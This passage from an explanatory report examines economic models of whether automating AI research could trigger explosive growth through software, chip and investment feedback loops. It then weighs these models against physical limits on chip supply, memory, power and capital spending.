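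Ho and Whitfill also consider the case in between, an elasticity of exactly 1. Fixed compute then slows an explosion without setting a limit, and hyperbolic growth requires a higher r. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, extra AI labour has only a third of the effect, so r has to be above 3 instead of 1. None of their central estimates of r is that high.

Davidson and Houlden also assume an elasticity of 1, but their adjustment for experiments only lowers r from 4 to 3. They argue that companies have never been able to run many experiments at the largest scale, so past progress already reflects that shortage. If they had cut r by two-thirds, their final value after the other adjustments would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2. This disagreement matters more than the difference between the estimates for vision and language. Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the disagreement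 with experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

### Efficiency and capability

Jones's equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many different tasks, and AI can improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all, or in efficiency, which is the work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Doing the same task better counts as an efficiency gain.

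Humans do whatever AI can't, and their number is fixed, as is the stock of chips. The tasks are complements, so progress on some of them can't fully make up for neglecting others. An explosion then requires both of these conditions:

- **Efficiency:** each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the amount of work that AI can do on the tasks open to it.
- **Capability:** each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the amount of research that would be possible if AI labour were unlimited and only the human tasks held it back.

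Let η (eta) be the percentage by which efficiency rises when the level of AI technology rises by 1 per cent, and let μ (mu) be the percentage by which the share of tasks left to humans shrinks. If σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the returns are

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Growth eventually accelerates only if the smaller of the two is above 1, in which case the model blows up in finite time.

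If efficiency improves fast enough but capability doesn't, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but the remaining tasks still have to wait for humans. Fast enough improvement in capability alone lets AI take on more and more tasks, but the same chips have to do all of them. Total research effort can't exceed that of the human researchers plus the AI researchers the chips can run, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow unless efficiency improves.

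In this model, unlike most earlier ones, humans always do some share of the tasks. That share only has to shrink fast enough, because the same number of people can then concentrate on fewer tasks. With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, halving the human share raises the limit on research about sixfold.

His central estimate of the efficiency returns is 1.07. He combines four measures of how fast AI efficiency has grown at a fixed level of performance. The measure closest to what he needs is based on the falling price of running openly available models at a given score on a test of graduate-level science. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, it shows efficiency growing about 3.2-fold a year. He gives this measure half the weight and divides the rest equally between the training efficiency of language models, the training efficiency of vision models, and Gundlach and colleagues'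 very low figure for gains that don't depend on scale. The weighted average is about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year.

Whether the estimate is above or below the threshold depends on the weights. If all four measures had equal weight, the efficiency returns would be 0.92. Without the figure from Gundlach and colleagues, they would be 1.26. Even at 1.07, acceleration would be slow. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency would eventually take about 96 per cent as long as the one before, so efficiency would have to improve about 40,000-fold before the pace of progress doubled.

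The capability returns are much higher, at 3.45. Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the share that AI can do from the growing length of the tasks it can complete. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. To convert task length into a share of the work, he uses 96 tasks that METR, an evaluation organisation, has timed people doing. He estimates that each time the length of the tasks AI can do doubles, it takes over about 60 per cent of the work still left to humans.

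This rests on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest taking 18.5 hours. The capability returns would have been about 1.4 if he had included every task longer than one hour, or if he had assumed that tasks couldn't replace one another at all. With both changes, they would have been about 0.5. So the capability condition can fail too, but usually only if several estimates are wrong in the same direction.

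To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with values drawn at random from a range for every input.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met | 49% |
| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
| Neither fast enough | 7% |

Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the simulations. Both conditions held in 85 per cent of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of those in the fifth with the slowest. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent.

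The 49 per cent is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, as Tadepalli stresses. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and nobody knows how likely each value within them is. The data also describe past AI development, when compute and staff were both growing. They cover different periods, with price figures running from April 2024 to November 2025 and staff figures starting in late 2022. Most importantly, the simulations only vary the inputs to one model, so they can't show how likely it is that the model is wrong.

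The model leaves out some things that could make an explosion more likely. AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task, although its choices might improve all the other work. The model also can't describe what happens if AI takes over every task, which some experts expect within a few years. Human work would no longer be a bottleneck, and the outcome would depend on efficiency, as it does when L = CA in Jones's equation.

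The largest omission in Tadepalli's model has the opposite effect. All the compute runs AI researchers and none runs experiments, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure can't occur. He includes experiments only indirectly, at the top of his range for the growth of research effort. If that were the true growth rate, the efficiency returns would be 0.80 instead of 1.07.

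## Algorithms, chips and investment combined

Estimates of the returns to software research lie close to the threshold for acceleration, but they assume that the stock of chips stays fixed. It is unlikely to stay fixed for long, because AI that can do software research could also help design better chips, and the money it earns could buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these feedback loops in one economic model. In the model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth can then explode even if none of the loops is strong enough to cause this alone.

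### Two loops that fade alone

Two technologies are enough to show how this happens. Effective compute depends on software efficiency, chip quality and the number of chips. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, but developers can swap old chips for better ones at no cost. Suppose also that AI does all the research and that researchers work perfectly in parallel. Both technologies have returns of 0.6, so each doubling of cumulative research on either produces 0.6 doublings of its quality.

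If only software improves, a doubling of research adds 0.6 doublings to the AI workforce. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 1.59 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the first ten take about 171 years. The result is the same if only chips improve.

If software and chips improve together, a doubling of research adds 0.6 doublings from each, or 1.2 in all. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 0.79 times as long as the last. If the first again takes a year, ten take about 4.4 years, and growth in both technologies becomes infinite in the model after 4.8 years. Growth accelerates because gains in each technology speed up research on the other, even though neither has become easier to improve.

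A feedback loop can run entirely between fields. Suppose better chips help only software research, and better software helps only chip research. If each doubling of chip quality eventually produces half a doubling of software efficiency, and each doubling of software efficiency produces three doublings of chip quality, then one doubling of chip quality eventually leads to another one and a half.

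### How output pays for research

In the earnings loop, AI earns the money to buy more chips. The economic loop extends this by having some of the AI on those chips do research, which raises output further. Kremer's population model had the same structure, with food in place of output and people in place of chips.

If AI and robots did all the work in the economy, doubling effective compute, along with machines and buildings, could double output, which would pay for twice as many chips. Production therefore has returns of 1, so growth is exponential if nothing else improves, just as it is for the chip that earns a fifth of a new chip every year.

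Production is already at the threshold for hyperbolic growth, so research has to add only a little to cross it. Research outside AI also counts, because a better engine or a cheaper building material makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can buy more chips.

### The condition for an explosion

Whether the combined loops accelerate depends on how much further effective compute each doubling of effective compute produces. Suppose AI does a tenth of the work in chip research. Doubling effective compute then adds a tenth of a doubling to research effort. Davidson and colleagues set the returns to chip research at about five doublings of chip quality per doubling of effort, so chip quality eventually gains about half a doubling.

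The other activities contribute in the same way. With their calibration, growth explodes if

s + 5c + 0.53g + y > 1

Each letter is the share of an activity's work that AI does:

- **s is the share of software research.** Its returns are about 1, so fully automated software research gives back one doubling for each doubling of effective compute.
- **c is the share of research on chip quality.** It counts five times as much, because chips have improved very quickly relative to the growth in research on them.
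- **g is the share of general research,** meaning research on everything else. Each doubling of it adds about 0.53 doublings to output and hence to the number of chips the economy can buy.
- **y is the share of production.** Its returns are 1, as in the economy run by AI and robots.

If the four terms add up to exactly 1, each doubling leads to exactly one more, and growth is exponential.

If AI does the same share of every activity, the sum is 7.53 times that share, which reaches the threshold of 1 at about 13 per cent. If AI does only chip research, the sum is 5c, which reaches 1 at 20 per cent. If it does only software research, it reaches the threshold only when it does all of the work.

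| Activity | Returns | 13% of everything | 20% of chip research | 100% of software research | 100% of software research, 5% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 0.13 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Chip research | 5 | 0.66 | 1 | – | 0.25 |
| General research | 0.53 | 0.07 | – | – | 0.03 |
| Production | 1 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.05 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |

Chip research accounts for two-thirds of the total when AI does the same share of everything. The 13 per cent threshold therefore depends mostly on the estimate for chips.

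A blow-up can still be far off once the threshold is passed. At 14 per cent automation the sum is only 1.05, and growth would accelerate very slowly, like the hyperbola with p = 1.01 that took 144 years to reach infinity.

### Returns to chip research

With returns of 5, each doubling of chip quality takes only about 15 per cent more research than the last. Thorstad's figures give a similar increase, 14 per cent, if chip capacity doubled every two years.

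History may be a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, also start from returns of about 5. That figure counts every input to hardware research, including equipment. If thinking makes up 60 per cent of the inputs, the returns to thinking alone are about 3. They double this to 6 because a developer with better chips can train smarter AI as well as run more of it. They then lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and somewhat further because many experts expect the current kind of chip to approach fundamental limits. They still think the returns are comfortably above 1.

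The next table shows how the thresholds change if the returns to chip research are lower and everything else stays the same.

| Returns to chip research | Threshold if AI does the same share of everything | Threshold for chip research alone | Total with 100% of software research and 5% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 20% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 15% | 25% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 1.23 |
| 1 | 28% | 100% | 1.13 |

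Even a large error in the estimate for chips wouldn't bring the total in the last column below 1, but an error in the estimate for software could. With chip returns at 5, the total falls to 1 if returns to software research are 0.67, which is within the range of most published estimates.

### A blow-up within six years

The last column describes Davidson and colleagues' simulation, in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in the other sectors. The model reaches infinity within six years.

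The 5 per cent is essential to this result. Software research alone brings the total to exactly 1, which would make growth exponential. The other three activities supply everything above 1, with chip research contributing about three-quarters of it. All three make chips better or more numerous, so the blow-up depends on the part of the process that involves factories.

Several assumptions make the date so early. One is that automation happens suddenly, whereas AI would probably take over software research over several years. The six years start only when that automation is complete. Sudden automation also makes research much faster on the first day, before any feedback. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation of software alone, this initial jump contributed far more than the feedback did.

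The simulation also uses very high investment rates. These bring the date forward but don't affect whether growth explodes, because the investment rate isn't part of the condition for explosive growth. The rate also can't keep rising. If the share of world output spent on AI compute rose 50-fold, the stock of chips would eventually gain between five and six extra doublings, and the share could hardly rise 50-fold again.

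The model assumes that chip research keeps its historical returns, as if Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could continue indefinitely. If chip quality reached a limit, the total would drop from 1.33 to 1.08. Growth would still accelerate, but so weakly that the blow-up would come much later.

The most doubtful assumption is that money spent on chips immediately becomes working chips. Meta's account of its own chips suggests about two years from the start of design to production, which would allow three rounds of improvement in six years. By Ord's theorem, a minimum delay in the chip and investment loops would rule out a blow-up in this scenario, because software alone produces only exponential growth, though that growth could still be extremely fast.

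However, 5 per cent is a cautious figure for chip research. Much of chip design is done on computers, and AI that could do all software research could probably do more than 5 per cent of it. If AI did 25 per cent of chip research, the total would rise from 1.33 to 2.33. The case for acceleration is therefore considerably stronger than the case for six years.

Both depend on how AI's work combines with human work. Under the condition, if AI does 5 per cent of chip research, each doubling of effective compute adds a twentieth of a doubling to research effort, without limit. A millionfold increase in compute doubles the effort, and a trillionfold increase quadruples it, while people still do the other 95 per cent of the tasks. This requires an elasticity of substitution of 1, at which enough work on some tasks can always make up for a shortage on others.

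### How slow tasks hold back the rest

If tasks are complementary inputs, doing a few of them very well soon stops adding much to output. Trammell and Korinek explain that when complementary inputs grow at different speeds, the growth rate of output converges to that of the slowest-growing input, which also ends up earning nearly all the income. This result is often named after the economist William Baumol, whose examples included live entertainment, where productivity barely rises and costs keep going up.

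*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) applies this to research. In its main example, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5. About two-thirds of research spending is researchers' pay, and the other third goes to equipment, buildings and materials. If machines became infinitely productive at everything in that third, research would go only (3/2)², or 2.25, times as fast. If AI could improve only half of that third, because the other half consists of things like telescopes and centrifuges, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

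AI can achieve much more by taking over tasks from people. The table shows the maximum speed-up in his example if AI is infinitely productive at everything it does.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up depends more on the share of human tasks AI takes over than on how intelligent it is. Even the most intelligent AI would have to take over slightly more than half of them. If it takes over 80 per cent, machines have to become only about ten times as productive.

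These figures are a serious problem for the six-year simulation. With an elasticity of 0.5, AI that was infinitely productive at tasks taking up 5 per cent of a research budget would make research 11 per cent faster. Given returns of 5, chips would eventually be about 67 per cent better than they would have been without it. After that, more compute would bring no further gain unless AI took over more tasks.

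The evidence for an elasticity of 0.5 comes mainly from Benjamin Jones's study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It measured how the contributions of people in a team combine, and AI might combine with people differently. Jones's informal evidence is more direct. A computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that speed. But he accepts that AI could speed up research enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as software design. His argument is therefore weakest for software, the one field that the simulation fully automates, and strongest for chips and production.

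He also points out that slow tasks can bottleneck each field of research, and that the fields that advance slowly can then bottleneck the economy as a whole.

### An explosion that takes forty years

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much these bottlenecks would slow an explosion. It builds on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who argued that slow tasks might restrain growth, but that growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

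Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output, and on their assumptions an infinite amount of it would raise total output by less than 1 per cent. Infinite productivity at thinking tasks that account for a third of output would raise total output by less than a fifth.

They argue that past automation worked the same way. By their estimate, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks, productivity growth would have been at least 87 per cent lower. The main benefit of automation came from moving more tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

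The data on automation are the weak point. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that gap would shrink to 0.1 percentage points.

In their model of the future, automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. They run it with two assumptions about machines:

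- **Machines continue to improve as they have in private business.** Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13 per cent higher than they would have been at a constant rate of growth.
- **All machines improve as fast as in the computer industry.** Growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

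The second result shows how much slow tasks can delay a blow-up. Jones and Tonetti simplify that version of their model to dA/dt = kA^p, with a growth exponent of 2.06 and an initial growth rate of 4.2 per cent. The formula for t* gives a blow-up after about 23 years. In the full simulation, which starts in 2020, the blow-up takes about 40 years because people remain essential until machines have taken over nearly every task.

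In May 2026, Charles Jones presented newer simulations in slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In the version based on the computer industry, growth reaches 13 per cent a year, compared with about 10 at the same point in the earlier simulations. The slides also show that information technology has remained no more than about 4.5 per cent of American output, even as computers spread. Prices fell fast enough to offset the growth in use, as happens when cheap computing can't replace other inputs. In a working paper with the same title, he concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold it back.

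Long-run growth depends heavily on whether the last few tasks are ever automated. Growth explodes if machines can do every task, but if 3 per cent of tasks always need people, it eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. In the version based on private business, the two paths look the same for 75 years, so no one could tell early on from growth figures which path the economy was on.

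### Whether automation can outrun the bottlenecks

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough. As in Tadepalli's model, the limit on output rises as the human share of tasks shrinks.

Benjamin Jones's elasticity gives a rough estimate of how quickly the human share of research tasks must fall for the chip loop to sustain itself. If AI already does its own tasks almost instantly, halving the human share quadruples the pace of research, which is two doublings. In chip research, with returns of 5, two doublings of effort eventually produce ten doublings of chip quality, and therefore of effective compute. So the loop can sustain itself if the human share halves again by the time effective compute has doubled ten times, or grown about a thousandfold. Growth accelerates if the halvings come sooner.

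This requirement is fairly weak for chips, since effective compute takes about three years to double ten times at the recent pace of tenfold growth a year. Returns for software are about 1, so two doublings of effort produce only two doublings of effective compute, and the human share would have to halve each time effective compute quadrupled. With an elasticity of 0.3 instead of 0.5, each halving of the human share would produce about 1.4 doublings of effort, and both requirements would be stricter.

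However, the human share has to keep halving. If it stopped at 10 per cent, research could go at most 100 times as fast as if people did every task, and the loop would fade near that limit. The last tasks left to people would probably involve physical equipment and waiting for results, which more compute or intelligence would not necessarily make easy to automate. A fixed 5 per cent share, as in the six-year simulation, would not meet the condition if the tasks were complements.

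The two sides therefore agree on more than their main conclusions would imply. Jones and Tonetti also get infinite growth when machines can do everything, and growth in their simulation accelerates slowly partly because they calibrate it to past machines. Even in their faster version, machines improve only about 10 per cent a year, whereas the effective compute behind AI has grown about tenfold a year. Their model also has a single stock of ideas with low returns, so it can't represent software and chips improving each other unusually quickly. But if they are right about how strongly the economy depends on its slowest tasks, AI could progress very fast for a long time while the economy grows only modestly, which would limit the money available for chips.

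### Investment in GATE

Epoch AI includes most of the same loops in *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the world economy. Investment pays for chips, factories, data centres and research on software and hardware. These raise effective compute, which determines what share of tasks AI can do and how many AI workers are available for each. The extra output then pays for further investment.

*GATE* models the supply of chips more realistically than the six-year simulation because it includes adjustment costs, which make each additional unit of compute more expensive the faster the stock grows. Users can also set a limit on hardware efficiency and make tasks complementary.

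The model calculates investment rates instead of assuming them. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment to maximise the value of all present and future consumption. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, the planner can put more than 10 per cent of world output into compute, about 50 times the actual share at the time. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. The Stargate project, one of the largest commitments announced by then, was for $500 billion.

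The planner invests so much because the reward is so large. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance that the investment will pay off. Real investors don't know this, and they can't collect all the benefits of the research they fund. *GATE* has optional settings that account for both problems, and using them would normally reduce investment. Its results therefore show that very high investment could be worthwhile, but are weak evidence that anyone will choose it.

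*GATE* leaves out AI's effect on general research, which is the term with returns of 0.53 in the condition for an explosion. Epoch AI explains that including it would often produce hyperbolic growth. Future consumption would then be unlimited, so the planner would have no finite total to maximise. Such a model would probably also need explicit limits on energy, heat and raw materials.

Models that leave out one of the feedback loops that could cause a blow-up often predict that growth levels off after full automation. The omission may itself produce this plateau, so the plateau is not evidence against a blow-up. Epoch AI accepts that the omission may make *GATE* underestimate growth. But *GATE* also leaves out shortages of training data, which could make it predict that AI can do the work sooner than it really will. After working with the model, Epoch AI came to think that explosive growth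 could happen in a wider range of scenarios than it had expected.

### The odds for each loop

In March 2025, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought estimated how likely each loop is to sustain acceleration once AI has fully automated the work involved. They also added up the returns of different loops to judge how the loops would perform together.

| Loop | Probability alone | Probability combined with the loops above it |
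|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | – |
| Chip technology | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production | about 80% | about 90% |

They are most confident about chip production because the argument is simple. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories, so returns start at 1, and any improvement in the robots' design pushes them higher. Scarce raw materials could pull returns below 1, but innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

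The combined figures are lower than they would be if the three loops were independent. With independent loops, the probability that at least one was strong enough alone would be 96.5 per cent, and adding their returns together could only increase it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill settle on 90 per cent because they expect the loops to succeed or fail together. For example, all three would be weaker if greater intelligence did little to speed up research.

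These are personal judgements from a self-described rough research note, and they leave out regulation and any other human decision to slow AI down. They also assume full automation, which excludes the slow human tasks that delay the explosion in Jones and Tonetti's model. For chip production, full automation means robots that can build an entire chip factory without human labour, so the loop with the best odds also needs the most construction before it can start.

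## How fast hardware can be built

The combined models reach infinity so soon partly because spending in them produces working chips without delay. Real chips are made in factories, whose output has so far grown exponentially.

### Growth of the chip stock

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, doubling in less than five months, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT. In Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, Nvidia's sales add up to the computing power of about 77,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022 and about 450,000 a year later.

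The installed stock of chips is the sum of all past additions, minus chips that owners have retired or not yet plugged in, and it grows at a different rate from annual additions. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. That total tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were added that year, 2.7 times the additions in 2024.

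If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, about 33 million H100-equivalents will join the stock in 2026, making it 2.7 times as large. Another 83 million in 2027 will make it 2.6 times as large as the year before, and its growth will gradually settle at 2.5-fold a year. The stock's growth rate can therefore fall for several years while additions grow at a steady rate. If additions instead stayed at their 2025 level, the stock would still grow by two-thirds in 2026, but it would increase by the same amount each year after that.

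Neither measure appears to be growing hyperbolically, which would require its doubling time to shrink. If additions had followed a hyperbola with p = 1.2 since the start of 2024, beginning with the same nine-month doubling time, they would have been doubling in less than five months by autumn 2026. Each quarter's sales would by then have been about twice what the exponential gives. Epoch AI instead sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

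The fall from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth isn't good evidence of a long-run slowdown, because the growth in 2023 was a one-off response to a new product. The record also doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth later, because AI still does little of the physical work of making chips.

Growth over a single quarter is even less informative. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the total computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by only about 65 per cent, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to more powerful TPU models.

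An H100-equivalent is also an imperfect unit. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* explains that it compares chips by peak speed, in 8-bit operations per second, but their actual speed also depends on memory and the connections between chips. By a newer index that includes both, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Hardware may therefore be getting more useful considerably faster than the sales figures suggest.

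A single developer can grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that its compute had been growing about fourfold a year. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire xAI data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, which gave it more chips without anyone making new ones. Taking over existing chips is probably the fastest way for a project to get more hardware during a take-off, but a developer that went from 12.5 per cent of the world's chips to all of them would double its hardware only three times.

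### Chips and memory

AI chip production depends on several industries and can grow only as fast as the slowest of them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) identifies the main chokepoints. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and is now the most expensive part of an AI chip.

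Companies can buy more processors quickly, at least at first. Factories print chips on silicon discs called wafers, and most advanced wafers are used for phones, personal computers and network equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used only about 11 per cent of the advanced wafer supply for AI chips in 2024 and 2025. They could get more wafers by outbidding other customers.

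AI chip production can't grow for long by taking a larger share of the existing wafer supply. Annual sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and the performance of each chip about 1.6-fold, so the number of chips sold must grow about 1.56-fold. If each chip needed the same amount of silicon, AI would use the entire 2025 supply of advanced wafers by about 2030. Further growth would then require new factories and more of ASML's lithography machines.

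AI labour could improve chip designs and help factories waste fewer wafers, but it could do much less to shorten the time wafers spend moving through the machines. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* allows for a lag of 16 weeks between the production of advanced wafers and the sale of the chips made from them, and 8 weeks for memory. If each round of a feedback loop needs new chips, it takes at least this long, and a fixed delay is enough to turn hyperbolic growth back into exponential growth.

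Money can relieve a bottleneck quickly, as it did in packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four American designers used nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. TSMC added capacity during 2025, the shortage eased, and the designers' share fell to between 80 and 85 per cent.

Memory then became the bottleneck, and spending has relieved it much more slowly. The market for high-bandwidth memory grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, yet the three suppliers are effectively sold out and Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines for them. If so, the delay comes from building the factories, and even buyers willing to pay almost anything must wait two years or more. AI researchers could ease the shortage by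 designing models and chips that need less memory.

### Data centres and power

Data centers take less time to build than chip factories. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The cloud company CoreWeave also cut the time it needs to bring delivered hardware into service, from about three months in early 2025 to weeks by the end of the year.

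Money has clearly helped, but it doesn't guarantee delivery. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its expected capital spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity it had ordered. Its chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). AI could plan sites, order parts and coordinate contractors better than people do, but it would need robots to pour concrete or pull cables.

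Electricity use has to grow almost as fast as spending on chips. Chips improve about as quickly in computation per watt as in computation per dollar, so each dollar spent on them requires about as many watts as before. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. Epoch AI gives inconsistent figures for the gain in energy efficiency, describing it both as 40 per cent a year and as a doubling every 2.7 years, which is 29 per cent a year.

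Continued growth in AI computing would require enormous amounts of electricity within a few years. At the end of 2025, OpenAI ran the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s on 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. If all new chips started from that figure and became 30 to 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, while the computing capacity added annually kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's AI chips would need roughly 600 to 800 gigawatts by the end of 2030, compared with the average of just under 500 gigawatts that the whole United States uses now.

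Much of that power would need new generators. Gas turbines are a popular choice because a data centre can run them on its own site instead of waiting for the grid. Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that surging demand has led GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power to expand production, and has brought Italy's Ansaldo Energia back to the US market. While factories are full, paying more mostly moves a buyer ahead of others in the queue. Higher prices increase turbine output only once they have funded new production lines. The same is true of the large transformers that connect power stations and data centres to high-voltage lines.

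AI labour is more likely to help with grid connections. Before a utility connects a large new customer, its engineers have to work out how the extra load will affect the rest of the network, and AI could do much of that analysis in hours. But if the network needs a new line or substation, someone still has to get permission for it and build it, and neither money nor intelligence can overcome a local authority's refusal.

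All of these delays could in principle be shortened, and companies have already shortened some of them. But removing one bottleneck has mostly exposed the next, as when memory replaced packaging as the constraint. The chip stock could grow hyperbolically only if all the essential steps kept getting faster together.

### How soon the money runs out

The cost of faster growth is easier to calculate. The computing power sold in a year equals the money spent multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. Spending therefore has to grow by

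growth in compute sold ÷ growth in computing per dollar

Epoch AI finds that computing per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, or grown 1.32-fold a year. To keep additions of computing growing 2.5-fold a year, spending has to grow about 1.89-fold a year (2.5/1.32).

Recent spending has nearly kept up with this. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole of 2026.

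If the four companies' spending grew from $730 billion by a factor of 1.89 a year, it would reach $9.4 trillion in 2030. Revenue figures in the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) imply a US output of about $32 trillion in 2026 and $46.6 trillion in 2036. Steady growth between those years gives about $37 trillion for 2030, so the companies' spending would equal about a quarter of US output.

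The table compares this exponential to a hyperbola with p = 1.2, in which additions also take nine months to double the first time. In both cases, computing per dollar improves at its usual rate. The percentages are spending as a share of projected US output.

| Year | Exponential: spending | Share of US output | Hyperbola: spending | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
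| 2027 | $1.4 trillion | 4% | $1.4 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.6 trillion | 8% | $3.4 trillion | 10% |
| 2029 | $5.0 trillion | 14% | $11.6 trillion | 33% |
| 2030 | $9.4 trillion | 25% | $77 trillion | 207% |

Exponential growth in computing would cost more than total US output by 2033. Hyperbolic growth would reach that point about three years earlier, although the two would cost almost the same in 2027. Even if chip purchases began to follow the hyperbola in 2026, they could therefore do so for less than four years unless the economy or the price of computing also changed sharply.

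A somewhat larger economy would make little difference. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that US GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2 per cent at current prices. If that growth continued until 2030, exponential scaling's share of the economy would be 23 per cent instead of 25.

US output is used here only to show scale. The four companies also build abroad, some of their spending has nothing to do with AI, and many other companies buy AI chips. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) notes that AI investment adds less to American output than its size suggests because so much of it goes on imported goods. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 per cent of world output. From that starting point, the exponential would require spending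 of about $13 trillion in 2030.

Growth in spending could slow long before it reached a quarter of output, because the companies are running out of their own cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the four firms had $62 billion left over after capital spending in the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year before. Amazon's figure fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Further growth has to come from borrowing, outside investors or much higher revenue. However, an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, and Google has already committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

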